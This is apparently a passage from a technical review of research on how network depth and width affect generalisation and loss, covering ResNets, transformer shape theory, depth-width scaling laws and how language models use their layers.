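More recent measurements on ResNets show a benefit from depth over a similar range. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) found that the generalisation gap (test error minus training error) of ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 7.5 percentage points at 20 layers to 5.8 points at 110. They also varied the width of seven hidden layers from 64 to 4,096 units in fully connected networks with ten weight matrices, trained on MNIST. The gap stayed between 1.6 and 2.2 points, with no clear trend.

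These two series do not allow a fair comparison of depth and width, because they use different data and designs and the parameter count grows in both. Li and Xu propose a measure of complexity based on how many directions the features in each layer occupy. This measure fell as the networks became deeper or wider. In the width series, it fell by a quarter while the generalisation gap showed no trend, so it does not reliably predict the gap there.

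The results can fit the U-shaped curve, because the two sets of ResNets differ greatly in size. The 110-layer network has 1.7 million parameters, while the third stage alone of Nichani and colleagues' widest 100-layer network has about 46 million. When they reduced the first stage to eight channels, the test loss levelled off with depth and did not clearly rise, although those networks had not quite fitted the training data. Depth may therefore harm generalisation only in networks that are already very large for their training set.

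Narrowing a network does not reliably shrink the gap either. In *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) narrowed one layer of a six-layer network from 100 units to 10. The layer's outputs then occupied fewer dimensions, but an upper bound on the network's sensitivity to its input rose, and the gap did not fall steadily.

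### The best depth for a transformer

Early experiments on transformers suggested that shape hardly matters. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported that in models with more than six blocks, the loss depended almost entirely on the number of parameters. Levine, Wies and colleagues argued in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020) that depth helps only if the network is wide enough.

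Their theory uses the separation rank, a measure of how strongly a function ties two parts of its input together. The hierarchical rank at the last pooling step of a tensor network is one example.

Levine and colleagues simplified the transformer by removing its ReLUs, its normalisation and the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1. Each block then multiplies three copies of its input. After L blocks, every term in the output at one position also depends on (3^L − 1)/2 other inputs, counting repeats, or 13 for three blocks and 364 for six. The separation rank can therefore grow double-exponentially with depth, but only polynomially with width. A narrow network cannot represent that many combinations, so the rapid growth stops at a depth proportional to the logarithm of the width. Beyond that depth, extra depth and extra width raise the separation rank at similar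 rates.

Experiments on ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 blocks fitted this account. At a small parameter count, the deeper of two equally large networks did worse, because it was too narrow. At a larger count the two were about equal, and at a still larger one the deeper network did better. The size at which depth began to pay grew exponentially with the number of blocks. By extrapolating this trend, Levine and colleagues estimated the best shapes for models the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 family of language models, and for one with a trillion parameters:

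| Parameters | GPT-3 family, blocks × width | Estimated best, blocks × width |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 × 768 | 23 × 555 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 × 2,048 | 42 × 1,550 |
| 13 billion | 40 × 5,140 | 60 × 4,200 |
| 175 billion | 96 × 12,288 | 80 × 13,500 |
| 1 trillion | none | 95 × 30,100 |

By this estimate, the smaller GPT-3 models were too shallow and the largest was too deep.

In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) compared models of different depths at 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. To keep the parameter count fixed as they added blocks, they narrowed the feedforward layers, which process each position separately, and left the attention layers unchanged. They trained every model on about 131 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The test measure was perplexity, the exponential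 of the average loss per token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of which is always correct, has a perplexity of 10.

The best depths were 5, 12 and 24 blocks for the three sizes. Models with a single block had 1.6, 1.9 and 2.0 times the perplexity of the best model of their size, but most of the improvement came from the first few extra blocks. Perplexity rose slowly beyond the best depth, starting when the feedforward layers became narrower than the vectors entering them, so that their first matrix necessarily discarded information. The deepest models may therefore have done worse because of which part was narrowed.

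### New combinations of familiar words

Petty and colleagues also tested whether deeper models generalise better to new combinations of familiar parts, as the results on compositional targets would suggest. They fine-tuned the models on four tasks, including COGS, in which the model translates English sentences into logical formulas. The training sentences might use "hedgehog" only as a subject, while a test sentence uses it as an object.

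At equal size, deeper models were generally more accurate on the new combinations. The benefit levelled off at four to six blocks on COGS and at two to four on two of the other tasks, and these thresholds were the same for all three model sizes. On COGS, depth helped mainly with familiar words in new positions. When the sentence structure was new, as with clauses nested more deeply than in training, even the largest deep models failed.

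Deeper models also started fine-tuning with lower perplexity and fitted the training tasks better, so depth might have helped only indirectly. To check this, Petty and colleagues fine-tuned deeper models from earlier checkpoints whose perplexity matched that of a shallower model. In a second test, they compared models at points in fine-tuning where their loss on familiar kinds of example was equal. Deeper models still generalised better on COGS in both tests, though in the first this held only up to about six blocks.

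As in the experiments with extra linear layers, models generalised differently even when they fitted familiar data equally well. But these models cannot all represent the same functions, so expressivity may contribute to the difference. Both checks also used a single run for each model.

Expressivity does set a limit on some reasoning tasks. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can decide whether two points in a graph are connected. Under standard conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for inputs of every length. Like the other depth separations, the theorem does not guarantee that training finds the solution.

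### Separate terms for depth and width

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, usually from its parameter count and the amount of training data. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, replaced the parameter count with separate terms for width m and number of blocks ℓ:

loss = a/m^0.98 + b/ℓ^1.2 + c/D^0.30 + L₀.

Here D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. They fitted the formula to about 200 data points from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how language models improve with size and data, with an average relative error of 0.4%. The exponent for depth is the least certain, at 1.2 ± 0.3. If both size exponents are close to 1, doubling the number of blocks roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

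The best shape then follows from a short calculation. For a fixed parameter count N, roughly proportional to m²ℓ, the sum a/m + b/ℓ is smallest when

a/m = 2b/ℓ,

so width and depth should grow in proportion. With eight times as many parameters, both should double, which halves both terms. The loss due to limited size therefore falls as N^(−1/3), close to the exponent of 0.34 that the Chinchilla study had reported for the parameter count as a whole.

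Liu and colleagues assumed the form of the law based on earlier theory and experiments, and they left out terms that combine depth with width, which may matter in small models. They also note that actual best shapes do not follow a fixed ratio exactly. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) describes a fixed ratio as common in practice but says existing theory could not justify it as the best use of computation.

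### Whether a language model can be too deep

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, recommend that width grow much faster than depth. They trained 30 transformers with up to about 7 billion parameters. At a width of 512, after 6.4 billion training tokens, the losses were:

| Blocks | Parameters (millions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58 | 3.945 |
| 8 | 77 | 3.543 |
| 16 | 102 | 3.435 |
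| 24 | 127 | 3.468 |
| 32 | 152 | 3.441 |

Fahim and Karim infer a critical depth of about 16 blocks, beyond which extra blocks raise the loss. Their results are only weak evidence that extra depth does harm, because the loss falls again between 24 and 32 blocks, the loss at 32 blocks is only 0.006 higher than at 16, and each result comes from one run. The results are stronger evidence that doubling the depth from 16 to 32 blocks at this width did not help.

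Their larger models show a clearer difference at roughly equal size:

| Size | Wider model, blocks × width | Loss | Deeper model, blocks × width | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24 × 1,792 | 2.821 | 80 × 1,024 | 2.978 |
| 3 billion | 40 × 2,432 | 2.519 | 72 × 1,792 | 2.681 |
| 7 billion | 32 × 4,096 | 2.298 | 64 × 2,816 | 2.417 |

The deeper model in the last row has about 7% fewer parameters. With Chinchilla's exponent, this would raise the loss by at most 0.06, half the observed difference, even if the entire loss depended on size.

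Fahim and Karim's explanation is that the early blocks learn too little because the gradient shrinks on its way back to them. But by their own fit, the gradient at the first block of a 24-block model of width 512 is still about half as large as at the last block. They also trained with a version of Adam, so a gradient that is smaller by a constant factor should hardly slow learning.

The step size is another possible cause. Every model used the same peak step size, which may have suited the wider shapes better. These results therefore show only that very deep, narrow models did worse under one training recipe. Tuning the step size for each shape might reduce or remove the difference.

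Fahim and Karim's rule for the critical depth, 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width, does not fit the larger models. For a width of 2,432 it gives 19 blocks, but the best model with 3 billion parameters had 40. They also use the rule to suggest that the largest GPT-3 model, with 96 blocks, may be about four times too deep. The rule's failure at 3 billion parameters makes that extrapolation doubtful.

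The proposed scaling rules imply different changes in shape when the parameter count grows tenfold:

| Source | Networks | Depth multiplied by | Width multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and Le | Image classifiers | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Language models | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Levine and colleagues, from 1.3 to 13 billion | Language models | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Fahim and Karim | Language models | 1.4 | 2.7 |

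The last two rules match on growth but give different best depths for a given size. Levine and colleagues estimated a best depth of 54 blocks for 6.7 billion parameters. Fahim and Karim's direct comparison at about that size covered only 32 and 64 blocks, so the best depth could lie between them.

### How language models use their layers

Each block of a transformer has residual connections, so it adds an update to a vector that passes through the whole network. Depth could lower the loss in several ways. Blocks might build on the results of earlier blocks, as the layers of networks trained on hierarchical data did. They might instead move the vector along a smooth path, with deeper networks taking smaller steps. Or many blocks might make similar corrections, whose errors partly cancel.

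Liu and colleagues calculated how fast the loss should fall in the last two cases. If ℓ blocks make similar corrections, each contributes an error of order 1/ℓ. Independent errors add up to about √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. The loss near its minimum grows with the square of the total error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. On a smooth path, each step has an error of order 1/ℓ², so the total is of order 1/ℓ^1.5 and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³.

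They checked this by training residual networks of 6 to 48 blocks to imitate a network of 128 blocks. When all the blocks of the larger network had the same weights, which makes its path smooth, the exponent rose to about 3 by the end of training. When each block had its own random weights, the exponent stayed near 1. The exponent for language models, 1.2, is much closer to 1, the result for averaging.

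Measurements inside Pythia, a family of open language models, also fit averaging. Most of the middle blocks turn the vector by a small angle, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of blocks. Successive updates point in largely unrelated directions, whereas they would point in similar directions if the vector followed a smooth path.

Blocks may still form groups with different roles. When the largest Pythia model completes a sentence about where the Space Needle is, an earlier group of layers retrieves information about the building and a later group extracts "Seattle". Averaging could then happen within each group.

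Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped individual blocks of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as it processed school mathematics problems. Skipping a block in the first half of the model strongly affected later blocks. Skipping one in the second half changed the prediction for the current token but, except for a few blocks near the top, hardly affected the processing of later tokens. The second half therefore seems to refine the current prediction without producing intermediate results for later use.

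The models did not use their later blocks more for harder problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. Csordás and colleagues also used linear maps to try to predict the internal vectors of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Blocks at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model may spread a similar computation over more blocks.

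Residual connections may encourage this. At the start of training, each block adds an update of about the same size to a vector that grows from block to block, so later updates change its direction less. Larger weights in the later blocks could compensate, but weight decay penalises large weights.

Other evidence suggests that this use of depth is not inevitable. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems and found that the models used deeper blocks for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when the models learned to predict only the answers, and stronger still in MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT trained on answers alone scored 63%, compared with 48% for a standard transformer.

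Repeating layers adds depth without adding parameters, so models with equal parameter counts can require different amounts of computation. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* therefore recommends that comparisons separately state the number of stored parameters, the amount of training and the computation per use.

Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark scores across 132 open language models, even after they controlled for other measures of scale. But the models came from different developers, and the deeper ones may also have had better data or training methods. Averaging could explain how extra blocks improve a model without adding new kinds of computation.

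It remains unclear why the blocks become so similar. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes that earlier theory explained the effect of depth through the statistics of the data, but only for a simplified, linear form of attention. The paper investigates whether the nonlinear attention used in practical models could be the cause.

### Data seen only once

The image classifiers trained on the same pictures hundreds of times and could fit them almost perfectly. Large language models often train on each piece of text only once, so the loss on each new batch is measured on text the model has not yet learned from. Fahim and Karim therefore used the training loss to estimate the test loss.

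When a model makes a single pass through a large body of text, the gap between training and test loss is close to zero for every shape. A lower loss means the model has learned more from the same text, perhaps because it can represent the patterns better or because gradient descent finds them sooner. The bias in matrix completion concerned a choice between exact fits, which a single pass does not produce. The order in which a network learns features can still matter, since training stops before it has learned them all.

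Single-pass comparisons therefore provide little evidence about whether depth narrows the generalisation gap. Li and Xu's measurements on images address this question directly, but the networks they compared did not have equal parameter counts. For language models, the closest evidence is Petty and colleagues' comparison at equal fine-tuning loss, but it tests new combinations of words rather than new examples of the kind used in training.

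The amount of training can also change which shape does best. Petty and colleagues found that, at equal parameter count, the time per training step grew linearly with depth. A shallower model can therefore process more text in the same time, which could outweigh the advantage a deeper model has when both train on the same amount of text.
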